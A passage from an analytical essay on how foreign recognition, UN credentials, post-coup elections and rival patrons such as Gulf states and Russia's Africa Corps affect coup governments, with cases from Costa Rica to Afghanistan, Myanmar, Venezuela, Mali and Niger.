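The arbitrator was William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States. He quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that foreign powers deal with a government once it is established enough to give "reasonable assurance of its permanence" and of the people's acquiescence. In the summary by Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, Taft held that a government in peaceful control of a country need not conform to the previous constitution, and that other governments' refusal to recognise it did not change its status. Taft accepted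 that such a refusal can be evidence that a government lacks control, but the evidence is weaker when other governments refuse because they object to how it took power.

Britain nevertheless lost both claims. According to Probe International's *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* (1988), the banking transactions were "full of irregularities" and Costa Rica was free to annul them. Taft found that the money had gone to Tinoco and his brother as their government was collapsing. The oil concession failed because it breached Tinoco's own constitution. So a usurper can bind the state, but banks must expect his successors to contest any loan to him, and will charge more or refuse to lend.

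### The Tobar and Estrada doctrines

Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed a much stricter rule in 1907. Under it, governments would refuse to recognise any government that came to power by force until the country had freely chosen its leaders under its constitution. The five Central American republics wrote this rule into a treaty that year. In 1923 they agreed to a second treaty, which withheld recognition from coup leaders even if they later won an election. The African Union's Charter similarly bars coup leaders from standing for election.

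General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez tested the second treaty when he took power in El Salvador in December 1931. The United States and El Salvador's neighbours refused to recognise him, but he kept control of the country. Costa Rica and El Salvador renounced the treaty, and the United States recognised him in January 1934. He ruled for another ten years.

In 1930 Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice of recognising governments. He considered it insulting for foreign governments to pass judgment on another country's rulers, and Mexico had spent years bargaining with Washington for recognition of its own revolutionary governments. Under his policy, Mexico would make no declarations of recognition and would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit. Britain adopted a similar policy in 1980, when it announced that it would recognise states but no longer governments.

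Critics of the Estrada doctrine can point out that a government still takes a position when it decides whose ambassador to receive. Mexico itself recognised the exiled Spanish Republic until 1977, decades after Franco won the civil war. Britain made an exception to its own policy when it recognised Venezuela's opposition leader in 2019.

Under either the Estrada doctrine or the effective control test, a coup plotter can expect foreign governments to deal with him eventually if he can hold the country. Only the Tobar doctrine penalises him for how he took power, and the modern anti-coup norm partly revives that doctrine. The Lomé Declaration rules out tolerating or recognising coup leaders, but most African juntas have faced suspension while keeping their embassies and their seats at the United Nations.

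### What recognition delivers

No single authority grants recognition for the whole world. Different bodies control the benefits of recognition, so a government can have some without the others.

| Benefit | Who decides | What an unrecognised government faces |
|---|---|---|
| Seat at the United Nations | The General Assembly, advised by its Credentials Committee | The previous envoy usually stays |
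| Embassies | Each host government | Old diplomats may keep the building |
| Reserves held abroad | The bank that holds them, guided by its own government and courts | The bank refuses its payment orders |
| Loans from the IMF and World Bank | The lender, guided by its member governments | Payments stop while members disagree about who governs |
| Standing in foreign courts | Judges, who in Britain and the United States follow their own government's view | It cannot sue in the country's name |
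| Arms purchases | Exporting governments, within any UN embargo | It must find a seller willing to accept its orders |
| Power to invite foreign troops | The government sending them, though others judge whether the invitation was valid | Other states may treat the troops as invaders |

Effective control often settles the last of these. Mali's junta was suspended from the African Union, but when it asked UN peacekeepers to leave in June 2023, the Security Council ended the mission within weeks. The Council needed the cooperation of whoever controlled the airports and roads.

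The UN General Assembly chooses the nine members of its Credentials Committee every year, and they normally include China, Russia and the United States. The committee examines the documents that each government sends to appoint its delegates. If another country disputes a delegate's credentials, the Assembly's rules let the delegate keep the seat, with full rights, until the Assembly decides. The committee can therefore leave an ousted government's ambassador in place by putting off its decision, even if its members don't agree on who governs the country.

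The Assembly first postponed decisions on Afghanistan's and Myanmar's seats in December 2021, without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. It postponed both again a year later, along with a rival claim to Libya's seat, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). Earlier deferrals by the committee had kept the Taliban out during their first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, according to Dawn.

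The United Nations has formally left the Taliban's bid for Afghanistan's seat undecided, which makes it easier for the Assembly to change course later. Supporters of the ousted governments tend to describe the postponements as rejections. Afghanistan's envoy, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, told VOA that the United Nations had rejected the Taliban's bid (*Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country's seat*).

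### The Taliban

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as an insurgent army, not through a coup, but foreign governments faced the same question of whether to recognize them. The Taliban had a strong claim under the effective control test, since no rival government held any Afghan territory. Foreign governments instead asked the Taliban to form an inclusive government, respect human rights and act against terrorism.

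The most expensive consequence was the loss of the central bank's reserves. Afghanistan held about $9 billion abroad, some $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the United States froze the New York money within days. In 2022 President Biden set aside half of it for the Afghan people and moved it to a foundation in Switzerland, where the Taliban could not access it. The other half stayed in New York, where relatives of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks were claiming it to satisfy court judgments against the Taliban.

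A federal judge turned those relatives down in 2023. He reasoned in part that treating the central bank's money as the Taliban's would amount to recognising them as Afghanistan's government, which only the president could do. Non-recognition therefore kept the money from the Taliban's creditors as well as from the Taliban.

The Afghan economy shrank by about a quarter in 2021 and 2022. The freeze contributed, but so did the sudden loss of the foreign aid that had paid for about three-quarters of public spending. Some aid still arrives outside the government's control. Humanitarian agencies reached 4.7 million people in the first three months of 2026, although donors had supplied only 15 per cent of the $1.71 billion needed that year (United Nations, 2026). These losses did not dislodge the Taliban or persuade them to reopen secondary schools to girls.

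In July 2025, Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government, and President Putin received its ambassador the following January. Russia's recognition could not release money that American and European banks held, and it did not end the separate UN sanctions on the Taliban. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026) records that Russia joined a unanimous vote in February 2026 to keep those sanctions in force. China also voted for them but asked the Council to adjust them to conditions in Afghanistan.

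By November 2026, Russia was still the only country that had recognized the Taliban government. IANS nevertheless counted four governments that had accepted Taliban ambassadors: China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Ambassadors from five countries, most recently Belarus, had presented their credentials in Kabul since 2023. *A System Working* (Andisha 2026) reports that some twenty European governments want to talk to the Taliban about deporting Afghans. Andisha, an ambassador of the ousted government, considers it a success that the Taliban have been denied Afghanistan's UN seat, but he accepts that the ousted government's missions depend on support that other states can withdraw.

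The Taliban's failure to obtain the UN seat is partly circular. *Taliban's bid for UN seat rejected for third time* (Yousaf, 2023) reports that the committee turned down their third bid, in December 2023, because they lacked international recognition. Each government can wait for the others to grant that recognition first. In August 2026 a UN spokesman told reporters that recognition was a matter for member states and that he knew of no move towards it, according to Radio Azadi, the Afghan service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

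The ousted government has gained little from keeping Afghanistan's UN seat. Radio Azadi reports that the country has lost its vote in the General Assembly because it owes more than $900,000 in dues. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* reports that in September 2026 the country again gave no speech in the Assembly's annual debate. The absences began in 2021. According to DW, diplomats said that year that Washington, Beijing and Moscow had apparently arranged for the Afghan and Myanmar envoys to drop off the list of speakers.

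### Myanmar's two representatives

Within weeks of the February 2021 coup, Myanmar's ambassador to the United Nations, Kyaw Moe Tun, asked the General Assembly for the strongest possible action against the coup, and the junta dismissed him the next day. He still holds the seat and works with the National Unity Government, which the army's opponents formed after the coup.

The generals have tried repeatedly to replace Myanmar's UN ambassador. In September 2026, five months after coup leader Min Aung Hlaing became a nominally civilian president following an election, his government announced that it had revoked the ambassador's status. It was also seeking legal action against him through Interpol, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy*. Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* quotes a foreign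 ministry statement that called his position "merely a temporary arrangement", which accurately describes the committee's method.

The committee again put off deciding who should hold Myanmar's seat, and the General Assembly left Kyaw Moe Tun in place on 2 December 2026. The government had nominated Aung Thurein, a former colonel, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026). DVB's Burmese-language service added that the committee had agreed without a vote. China and Russia, which arm Myanmar's rulers, sit on that committee, so they must not have thought the seat worth an open dispute.

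Other institutions have dealt with Myanmar's generals. When Myanmar's ambassador to Britain criticised the coup in 2021, his staff locked him out of the London embassy, and the British government accepted that the junta had ended his posting. In 2022 the junta's representatives defended Myanmar at the International Court of Justice against The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The court ruled against Myanmar on 19 November 2026. The judgment binds the state whoever governs it, much as a usurper's valid contracts bind the state under the Tinoco principle.

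The generals also sell natural gas to Thailand and China and buy weapons abroad. The coup cost them roughly $1 billion in government funds, which the United States froze. But their greatest losses have been of territory, which armed opponents took in a civil war that has killed more than 100,000 people. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by 191 civil society groups, welcomes the outcome at the UN General Assembly as a rejection of the army's bid for legitimacy, but concedes that the seat does not protect civilians from air strikes.

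The generals' persistence suggests that they still value the seat. In the payoff model, being denied the seat slightly lowers the value of power for rulers who want acceptance, and probably has little effect on officers who care mainly about money and security at home.

### Venezuela's president without a country

Nearly sixty foreign governments eventually recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela, although he had never governed the country. Nicolás Maduro began a new term in January 2019 after an election that the opposition and many governments considered fraudulent. On 23 January Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president, citing a constitutional clause on vacancies in the office. The United States recognised him that day.

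Recognition gave Guaidó authority over Venezuelan state property abroad. American law lets a bank rely on the secretary of state's certificate of who controls a foreign government's account, and the State Department issued one in Guaidó's favour within days of recognising him. His appointees took over Citgo, a large American oil refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank accepted his representatives.

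Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England, worth nearly $2 billion. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British judges had to accept their government's recognition of Guaidó. Neither side got to spend the gold.

Maduro had trouble borrowing too. He asked the IMF for $5 billion in March 2020 to deal with the pandemic, and the Fund refused because its members did not agree on who governed Venezuela. But his government kept its UN seat and won election to the Human Rights Council in October 2019. American oil sanctions began at almost the same time as recognition of Guaidó, so we cannot tell from the economic damage how much non-recognition alone hurt Maduro.

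Guaidó needed the army, but few soldiers joined him when he called for an uprising on 30 April 2019. Maduro could pay, promote and arrest officers, while Guaidó could offer them an amnesty and promise better times. In December 2022 opposition legislators voted to end Guaidó's interim government. Maduro held power until American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president, not the opposition, took over.

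### When recognition helped to remove a ruler

Côte d'Ivoire provides the best evidence that recognition is powerful. After the November 2010 presidential election, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner, and the UN mission certified the result. The Constitutional Council cancelled votes from the north and declared the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, the winner. Gbagbo stayed in the presidential palace while Ouattara governed from a hotel under UN guard.

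The General Assembly accepted Ouattara's ambassador in December, without putting off the decision as it had before. The West African monetary union gave Ouattara sole authority over the government's accounts at the shared central bank. The bank's governor, an ally of Gbagbo, let him keep drawing money until regional leaders forced the governor out in January 2011. Gbagbo then seized the central bank's offices in Abidjan, but the branch could not work normally without the headquarters in Dakar. Major commercial banks closed in February, and Gbagbo struggled to find cash for soldiers and civil servants.

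Even so, only a war removed Gbagbo from power. Former rebels who had held the north since 2002 advanced on Abidjan in late March. UN and French helicopters destroyed some of Gbagbo's heavy weapons, and Ouattara's forces captured him on 11 April. About 3,000 people died in the crisis. Recognition of Ouattara weakened Gbagbo's hold on his troops and made it easier for outsiders to justify using force, but Ouattara already had an army and controlled half the country.

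Deposed presidents Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti and Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone also kept their recognition and their countries' UN seats. American troops made it possible for Aristide to return to office in 1994, and Kabbah returned in 1998 after a Nigerian-led force drove out the junta that had overthrown him. The unrecognised government in Honduras faced no such force in 2009 and lasted until the election.

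Defenders of non-recognition can fairly say that it has aims besides removing a ruler. It also keeps public money from people who took power by force and gives foreign governments something to offer in exchange for reform. The argument about money is strong where a country has large assets in places that refuse recognition, as Afghanistan and Venezuela did. Outsiders can withhold much less from a poor country with few reserves abroad. Offering recognition in exchange for reform has achieved little with the Taliban, who have gained ambassadors and trade without meeting the conditions.

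Tinoco's fall comes closest to showing that non-recognition can bring down a government without an invasion. President Woodrow Wilson refused to recognise him and warned Americans against doing business with his government, which made it harder for him to borrow. Tinoco left Costa Rica in August 1919, but by then he also faced armed rebels and mass protests in the capital, and an assassin had just killed his brother, the minister of war.

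## Elections after coups as a way back to acceptance

Coup leaders can usually end foreign penalties by holding an election. The Lomé Declaration requires constitutional order, ECOWAS asks for an election date, and Section 7008 requires a democratically elected government. None of these rules defines how free the vote must be. Elections appeal to outside bodies as proof of civilian rule because they have a date and a result, whereas foreign officials would struggle to establish whether military officers still give orders to ministers.

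### Handing over power or confirming the coup leader

An election after a coup can return power to civilians or confirm the coup leader in office. According to The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, military coups since 1989 have ended in one of these two ways. In some countries, the junta withdrew and neither took part nor interfered in the vote, as in Thailand after the 2006 coup and Niger after the 2010 coup. In others, the junta rigged the election for its own candidate. This division leaves out juntas that hold no election and coup leaders who win an honest count because they are popular or have excluded their strongest rivals.

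Juntas commonly used to withdraw from power. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'Etat* (2025) reports that most juntas give up executive power and that the return to civilian rule takes four years on average. Powell's *The Return of Military Regimes* (2024) describes how African soldiers who seized power typically handed it to a civilian quickly, even when they meant to run for office later. In Mauritania, General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz took power in August 2008, stepped down in April 2009 and won the presidency that July. But as of November 2024, when Powell wrote, none of the African juntas that had taken power since 2021 had handed it to a civilian.

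The earlier record was worse than this contrast suggests. The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* lists eleven countries, including Algeria, Pakistan, Egypt and Thailand, where the military entrenched itself in power after coups between 1992 and 2017.

### Do outsiders bring elections about?

In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2014) used new data on coups and elections to compare the periods before and after 1991. The vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most of those after it led to competitive elections. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold such elections.

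*A coup for democracy* (Goemans 2014) attributes elections after coups to coup leaders' need for foreign aid. Soviet aid had ended, and the European Union and later the United States began to withhold aid from new regimes that did not promptly schedule elections. Without another donor, coup leaders had to comply or risk being unable to pay their troops.

Goemans adds that the demand for elections changes who attempts a coup. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, the president is at 8, and the median voter, whose preference decides a free election, is at 5. An officer who prefers 4 gains from a coup that leads to a free election, because policy moves from four points away from him to one. An officer at 9 loses, because policy moves from one point away to four. The officer at 9 therefore has reason not to attempt a coup, which would explain why Marinov and Goemans found fewer coups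 after 1992. The argument depends on voters choosing the winner, because if the officer at 9 can run in the election and control the result, he can move policy to 9.

Coup leaders may also want an election for their own reasons. Grewal and Kureshi (2018) begin *How to sell a coup* with the problem that such leaders have to justify both their rule and the way they came to power. In their data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, leaders who had overthrown an elected government were less likely to hold elections, except where they had ties to American military aid. One plausible reason is that they fear voters would re-elect the government they overthrew. In Nigeria, Muhammadu Buhari took over from an elected president after the coup of December 1983 and held no election before other officers removed him in 1985. Egypt's army, which did receive American military aid, held an election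 within eleven months of its coup.

In *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, Clayton Thyne and Kendall Hitch argue that coup leaders who have the support of democracies hold elections to keep it, while those who face condemnation turn to authoritarian rule to survive. They compared the reactions of states and international organisations with each country's later political course, and found that outside reactions played a key role in how democratic the new regimes became. Their conclusion about condemnation is hard to reconcile with Goemans's.

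In *Interrogating the 'Democratic Coup' Thesis*, a conference paper, Oisín Tansey and Alexander Schmotz point out that earlier work had inferred the effect of outside pressure from a country's dependence on aid, without looking at the penalties that outsiders imposed. Using data on sanctions meant to promote democracy, they found that such sanctions raised the chances of democratisation after a coup only where the country had weak links to autocratic governments.

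### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Marinov and Goemans ask whether a competitive election took place, Grewal and Kureshi ask whether coup leaders held elections to legitimate themselves, and Thyne and Hitch look at the level of democracy. These measures can diverge widely, as they do for Egypt. In 2013, two senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that continued aid would preserve American influence over Egypt's generals. Most of the aid continued and Egypt held an election, but it did not become a democracy.

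The studies also measure different kinds of pressure. Aid dependence shows how much a government could lose, while condemnation and sanctions show what outsiders did after the coup. If a coup leader schedules a vote because he fears losing aid, the threat has worked, but no sanction appears in the data. The cases with sanctions therefore include many of the leaders who were least willing to hold an election. So threats could lead to elections even if the countries under sanctions were later less democratic.

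Thyne and Hitch's argument may also have cause and effect reversed. Democracies have reason to support coup leaders who promise an early vote and to condemn those who start by arresting the opposition, so a leader's authoritarian plans may cause the harsh response. Their thesis still fits poorly with *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, which finds higher levels of democracy in countries under democratic sanctions. But that study covers authoritarian states in general, and a long-serving president may react differently from an officer in his first month in power. Differences in measurement explain some of the conflict but do not settle whether a particular junta would respond better to a penalty or to support.

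Domestic pressure may explain some of the elections that researchers attribute to foreign pressure. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, used a global dataset with the exact dates of coups, protests and institutional changes. They found that coups tended to bring democratic change when they coincided with mass protest, and that a coup nearly doubled the effect of protest on such change. Without protest, successful coups tended to make countries more autocratic. About 40 per cent of the coups in their data fell within a four-year window of mass protest, so researchers who leave out protest could mistake its effects for those of foreign pressure.

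Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019), in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, recount how the officers who took power in Sudan in 1985, before the anti-coup norm, promised civilian rule within a year and kept the promise as protests grew. Mwita Chacha and Powell argue that governments that took power in coups may also return to civilian rule voluntarily where the economy depends on trade and could suffer badly if investors lost confidence.

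### Coup leaders who stood and won

Since 2014, several coup leaders have stayed in power by winning the election that was supposed to end military rule. Four of them won in countries where the African Union's ban on coup leaders standing for election should have applied, although the Union never classed Chad's military takeover as an unconstitutional change of government. The vote shares below are the official results.

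| Country and winner | Election | Vote share | Time since takeover | African Union suspension ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi | May 2014 | 96.9% | 11 months | 17 June 2014 |
| Chad, Mahamat Idriss Déby | May 2024 | 61.0% | 3 years | Never suspended |
| Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema | April 2025 | 94.9% | 19 months | 30 April 2025 |
| Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya | December 2025 | 86.7% | 4 years 4 months | 22 January 2026 |

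In Egypt, the African Union asked for a return to constitutional order, and the United States asked for credible progress towards an elected civilian government. Al-Sisi left the army to run for president. The African Union's Peace and Security Council readmitted Egypt about three weeks after the vote, though the United States kept its hold on weapons until the following March. African heads of state had banned coup leaders' candidacies for all members in 2010, even though some members, including Egypt, had not ratified the African Charter on Democracy, which contains the same ban.

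In Chad, the Council set clear conditions but did not enforce them. In May 2021 it asked for a transition of no more than 18 months and said that members of the military council should not stand in the elections. In October 2022 a national dialogue organised by the authorities extended the transition by two years and allowed Déby, the son of the late president, to run. Security forces killed dozens of people who protested against the extension. The Council considered the matter the next month but did not suspend Chad. Soldiers killed one of Déby's main opponents, Yaya Dillo, about ten weeks before the vote. Because Chad had never been suspended, there was no suspension for the election to end, but it gave Déby a claim to rule that did not rest on the military council.

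Gabon's officers wrote a transitional charter that barred members of the transitional government and parliament from standing for president but did not exclude Oligui Nguema. The central African regional bloc lifted its sanctions in March 2024, more than a year before the vote. The African Union waited for the election and readmitted Gabon 18 days later.

The formal ban on junta candidates was stricter in Guinea. In September 2021 ECOWAS demanded an election within six months and said that no member of the junta could stand. The junta included the same ban in its transitional charter, but it missed the ECOWAS deadline and a later one at the end of 2024. In September 2025 voters approved a new constitution that dropped the ban and set a seven-year presidential term. Doumbouya, the junta's leader, then stood for president while Cellou Dalein Diallo, the best-known opposition leader, was in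 exile.

The Council readmitted Guinea 25 days after the election. The Commission's chairperson called for continued efforts to strengthen democratic governance and the rule of law when he recommended readmission, but the African Union's statement of his remarks includes no conditions.

Asiedu, in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*, describes how courts in both countries certified the election results, which turned military rulers into constitutional presidents without requiring real democracy. Certification also makes readmission easier to defend, because foreign officials can cite a court's ruling instead of judging the election themselves. The African Union disregarded a court that approved a takeover in Madagascar in 2025, but it accepted the court-certified results in Gabon and Guinea.

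### Myanmar and Mali

Myanmar's generals have gained less from their election. The army held the vote in three rounds between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, and the party it had founded won by a wide margin. The election authorities had dissolved the National League for Democracy, which had won the previous election, after it refused to register under the army's rules. The authorities cancelled voting in 65 of the country's 330 townships because of the civil war. Parliament, where the army appoints a quarter of the members, then chose the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, as president.

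China and Russia supported Myanmar's election. ASEAN sent no observers and did not endorse it. ASEAN has no rule against coup leaders standing, but its peace plan of April 2021 called for an end to violence, talks among all parties, an envoy and humanitarian aid. The plan did not ask for an election, so the generals could not meet ASEAN's conditions simply by holding one. The vote also did not win them Myanmar's seat at the United Nations, which the ousted government's ambassador still holds. The generals also face an armed rival, whereas the coup leaders in Gabon and Guinea controlled their countries. It is therefore hard to say whether foreign governments objected to a bad election or doubted that its winners would last.

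Mali's junta has declined to hold an election. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) argues that autocrats weigh the foreign rewards of multiparty elections against the effort and risk of controlling them. For Mali, those rewards had become small. ECOWAS had already lifted its economic sanctions in return for a promise of elections. Once Mali left the bloc, an election could win back its place in the African Union but not much else from its neighbours.

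### A limit on military rule or a price of readmission

Supporters of demanding elections after a coup say it shortens military rule. In Niger in 2010 and 2011, for example, General Salou Djibo organised elections and left office. Powell recalls that he and Chacha found that in as many as half of the coup cases between 1990 and 2017, the country qualified as a democracy within three years. Even elections that coup leaders win can have some value if they restore a legislature and a fixed presidential term.

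Critics can answer that plotters now have reason to expect the African Union to lift a suspension once they hold an election and win it. The African Union readmitted Egypt, Gabon and Guinea within a month of elections that their coup leaders had won.

In the payoff model, deterrence depends heavily on whether the coup leader may stand for election. In the earlier example, the coup had an even chance of success, ten years in power were worth 10, failure was worth −8, and success had to be worth more than 8 for the leader to act. If outsiders could make him leave after two years, success would be worth only 2 and his expected payoff would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, so he would not attempt the coup. If he can win the election and stay for ten years, a suspension as long as Gabon's 20 months deters him much less. Even if it removed the entire value of those months, success would still be worth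 about 8.3, enough for him to act.

The demand for an election probably shortened military rule while officers expected to give up power after the vote, although protest and trade may also have helped. Since 2014, the African cases fit the critics' account better. The four coup leaders who won elections are too few to show that the prospect of readmission has caused any coup, and officers in the Sahel have seized power apparently without wanting readmission.

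Enforcing the African Union's ban on coup leaders standing for election would also have drawbacks. Dahl and Gleditsch cite figures showing that 36.6 per cent of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, against 2 per cent of those who leave regularly. A coup leader who cannot stand and fears arrest has a strong reason to put off the vote. Guinea-Bissau's junta barred its leader from standing and then postponed the election by almost two years. Goemans notes that Djibo secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before Niger voted, which made it safer for him to leave but also made the coup less risky in retrospect. If a banned candidate stands anyway and wins, the African Union can enforce its rule only by keeping the country suspended while he governs, which in Guinea would mean at least seven more years.

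## Rival patrons that replace lost support

A junta has less need to hold an election if a foreign government replaces the money, arms or diplomatic cover that others have withdrawn. Such a government is a rival patron, or in some studies a "black knight".

Many governments ignore penalties against a junta without becoming its patrons. Plunkett and Tansey (2022) observe in *Contesting the Anti-Coup Norm* that coup leaders who face condemnation often find "quiet acquiescence or active support" elsewhere. Algeria acquiesced in 2022 when it left its border with Mali open despite the ECOWAS embargo. Russia supported Mali's junta by sending it fighters. Outsiders may be able to persuade or compensate a neighbour that only wants to keep trading, but a patron has its own stake in the junta's survival.

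In the payoff model, a patron reduces the penalty that a plotter expects. In the earlier example, a coup has an even chance of success, success is worth 10, and the plotter acts only if it is worth more than 8. A penalty of 4 would deter him. If he expects a patron to replace three-quarters of the loss, success is worth 9 and he goes ahead. He would give up again if the patron demanded concessions that reduced that value by 2, but much of what patrons ask for, such as mining rights or land, is a greater loss to the country than to the officers.

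### Gulf money for Egypt

Within a week of the Egyptian army's removal of President Morsi in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait pledged $12 billion. About $3 billion was in grants, $6 billion in deposits at the central bank and $3 billion in fuel. The total was about nine times Egypt's annual military aid from the United States, and 46 times the cash that Washington withheld that October. In August, while Western governments debated cuts, the Saudi foreign minister said Arab countries would replace any aid Egypt lost.

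The three monarchies wanted to keep Morsi's movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, out of power. Qatar had supported Morsi's government with several billion dollars, so not all Gulf money helped the army. Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz find that Saudi Arabia's support for Middle Eastern autocrats after the Arab Spring protests of 2011 varied mainly with the strength of its existing ties to them.

Gulf money could not directly replace American weapons, because Egypt's air force flew F-16s and needed American parts. But in February 2015 Egypt ordered 24 Rafale fighters from France, which lent it much of the money. Six weeks later, President Obama released the F-16s he had withheld.

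### Wagner and Africa Corps in Mali

Fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, began arriving in Mali in December 2021. They numbered about 1,000, and Western officials put their price at about $10 million a month. After Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023, the Russian defence ministry gradually replaced the company with Africa Corps, a force under its own command.

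Mali's payments to Africa Corps are poorly documented. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) summarises an article by Hassane Sissoko, who cites a report that Mali pays for armed escorts with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. Estimates of the force's size also conflict. The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* gives about 2,500 men in Mali alone, while the Los Angeles Times' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) gives 1,700 to 2,000 for Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso together. Both figures are far below the roughly 15,000 UN peacekeepers and French soldiers who served in Mali before the junta turned to Russia.

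The Russians have had mixed results against the insurgents. With Wagner's help, Mali's army captured Kidal, a separatist stronghold in the north, in November 2023. In July 2024, rebels and jihadists wiped out a column of Malian and Wagner troops at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border (Africtelegraph, *Ségou visée*). In 2025 the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM began a fuel blockade of the capital, Bamako, and destroyed more than 100 tankers in the first months. On 25 April 2026 JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked several cities at once, killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and retook Kidal.

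Africa Corps then relied more heavily on drones and aircraft. Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation cited by The Straits Times, found that after April, air strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week to almost sixteen, and weekly deaths from strikes rose from just under 25 to more than 60. The group expects the civilian deaths to help the insurgents recruit.

Government and Russian forces retook Kidal on 6 October, but a month later they had not reached Tinzaouaten, according to Soha's *Phiến quân JNIM gây thương vong nặng nề cho lính đánh thuê* (2026). The Vietnamese site also reports that about 300 Russians had died in Mali by the end of August, a figure drawn from hacked Russian government records. Garofalo argues in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali* (2026) that the Russians still have considerable firepower but struggle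 to turn it into lasting control of territory. In November, jihadists attacked army and Russian positions in Ségou, a farming region that had been a fairly safe area behind the front, according to PressAfrik's *Mali*.

But the junta still governs from Bamako. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that Africa Corps puts keeping regimes in power ahead of fighting jihadists, and that it is succeeding at the first goal.

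### The Niger mutiny of August 2026

Russian troops helped save Niger's junta from a mutiny by its own soldiers. The mutiny began on the night of 28 August 2026 at Base 101, beside Niamey's airport, where the Russians were living. They had been in the country since April 2024. Many of the mutineers came from special forces that had taken heavy losses against jihadists, according to Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant also cites media reports of late pay.

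The mutineers took fellow soldiers hostage, seized the base and attacked the area around the presidential palace and the state broadcaster. The presidential guard kept them out of the palace. The base's commanders asked Russia's Africa Corps for help, according to the Russian ambassador, Viktor Voropayev. Security sources cited in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mutinerie au Niger* (2026) said the Russians fought in the city and that at least one drone strike helped persuade mutineers to surrender. Loyal forces recaptured the base after about 24 hours. Niger's army chiefs then visited the Russians to thank them, according to the ambassador's account reported by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

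It is unclear whether the mutineers had planned a coup. The defence ministry first called the mutiny a breach of discipline, but Kommersant reports that an audio message declaring the government overthrown circulated in the mutineers' name. If the message was genuine, the mutiny fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome was uncertain until the Russians intervened.

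The African Union, which still had Niger under suspension, condemned the mutiny and again called for a return to constitutional order, New Vision reported. The Union can oppose both the junta and a violent attempt to replace it without contradicting itself, but its condemnation supported a ruler whom Russia was already protecting and who had little need to meet the Union's conditions.

Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at the consultancy Oxford Analytica, told the Los Angeles Times that a foreign force can deter coups because it has no competing local loyalties and may look stronger than national units. In the payoff model, such a force lowers the next plotter's chance of success, as Nigeria's jets did in Benin in 2025. This deterrence has limits, since the soldiers who mutinied in Niger did so on the base where the Russians were living.

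### Cover in the Security Council

Russia and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions. In January 2022 they blocked a statement supporting the ECOWAS sanctions on Mali. In August 2023 Russia vetoed an extension of separate UN sanctions on people who had obstructed Mali's 2015 peace agreement. Thirteen members voted for the extension and China abstained. The veto helped Mali's junta, which had asked for an end to the sanctions. Russia also had its own motive, because the veto ended the work of UN experts who had reported abuses by Malian troops and foreign partners, presumably Wagner.

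China and Russia have given Myanmar's generals less complete protection. In December 2022 both abstained on a Security Council resolution that demanded an end to violence and the release of political prisoners, which allowed it to pass, though it imposed no arms embargo. Most economic penalties for coups have come from the United States, the European Union and regional blocs, whose sanctions a Security Council veto cannot stop.

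### Continued trade with Myanmar

A junta can gain a lot from neighbours that only want to keep doing business, as Myanmar's has. When the French company TotalEnergies withdrew from the Yadana gas field in July 2022, the Thai company PTTEP took over as operator. Thailand kept buying the gas for its power stations.

Tom Andrews, then the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, calculated in 2023 that the army had imported at least $1 billion in weapons and related materials since the coup. Suppliers in Russia accounted for about $400 million, those in China for $267 million and those in Singapore for $254 million. Singapore's government opposed arms sales to the army and investigated the companies. Shipments from Singapore then fell by about 90 per cent within a year, but those from companies in Thailand roughly doubled. Pressure on a government willing to cooperate can therefore reduce supplies,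 though some of the trade will move to other countries.

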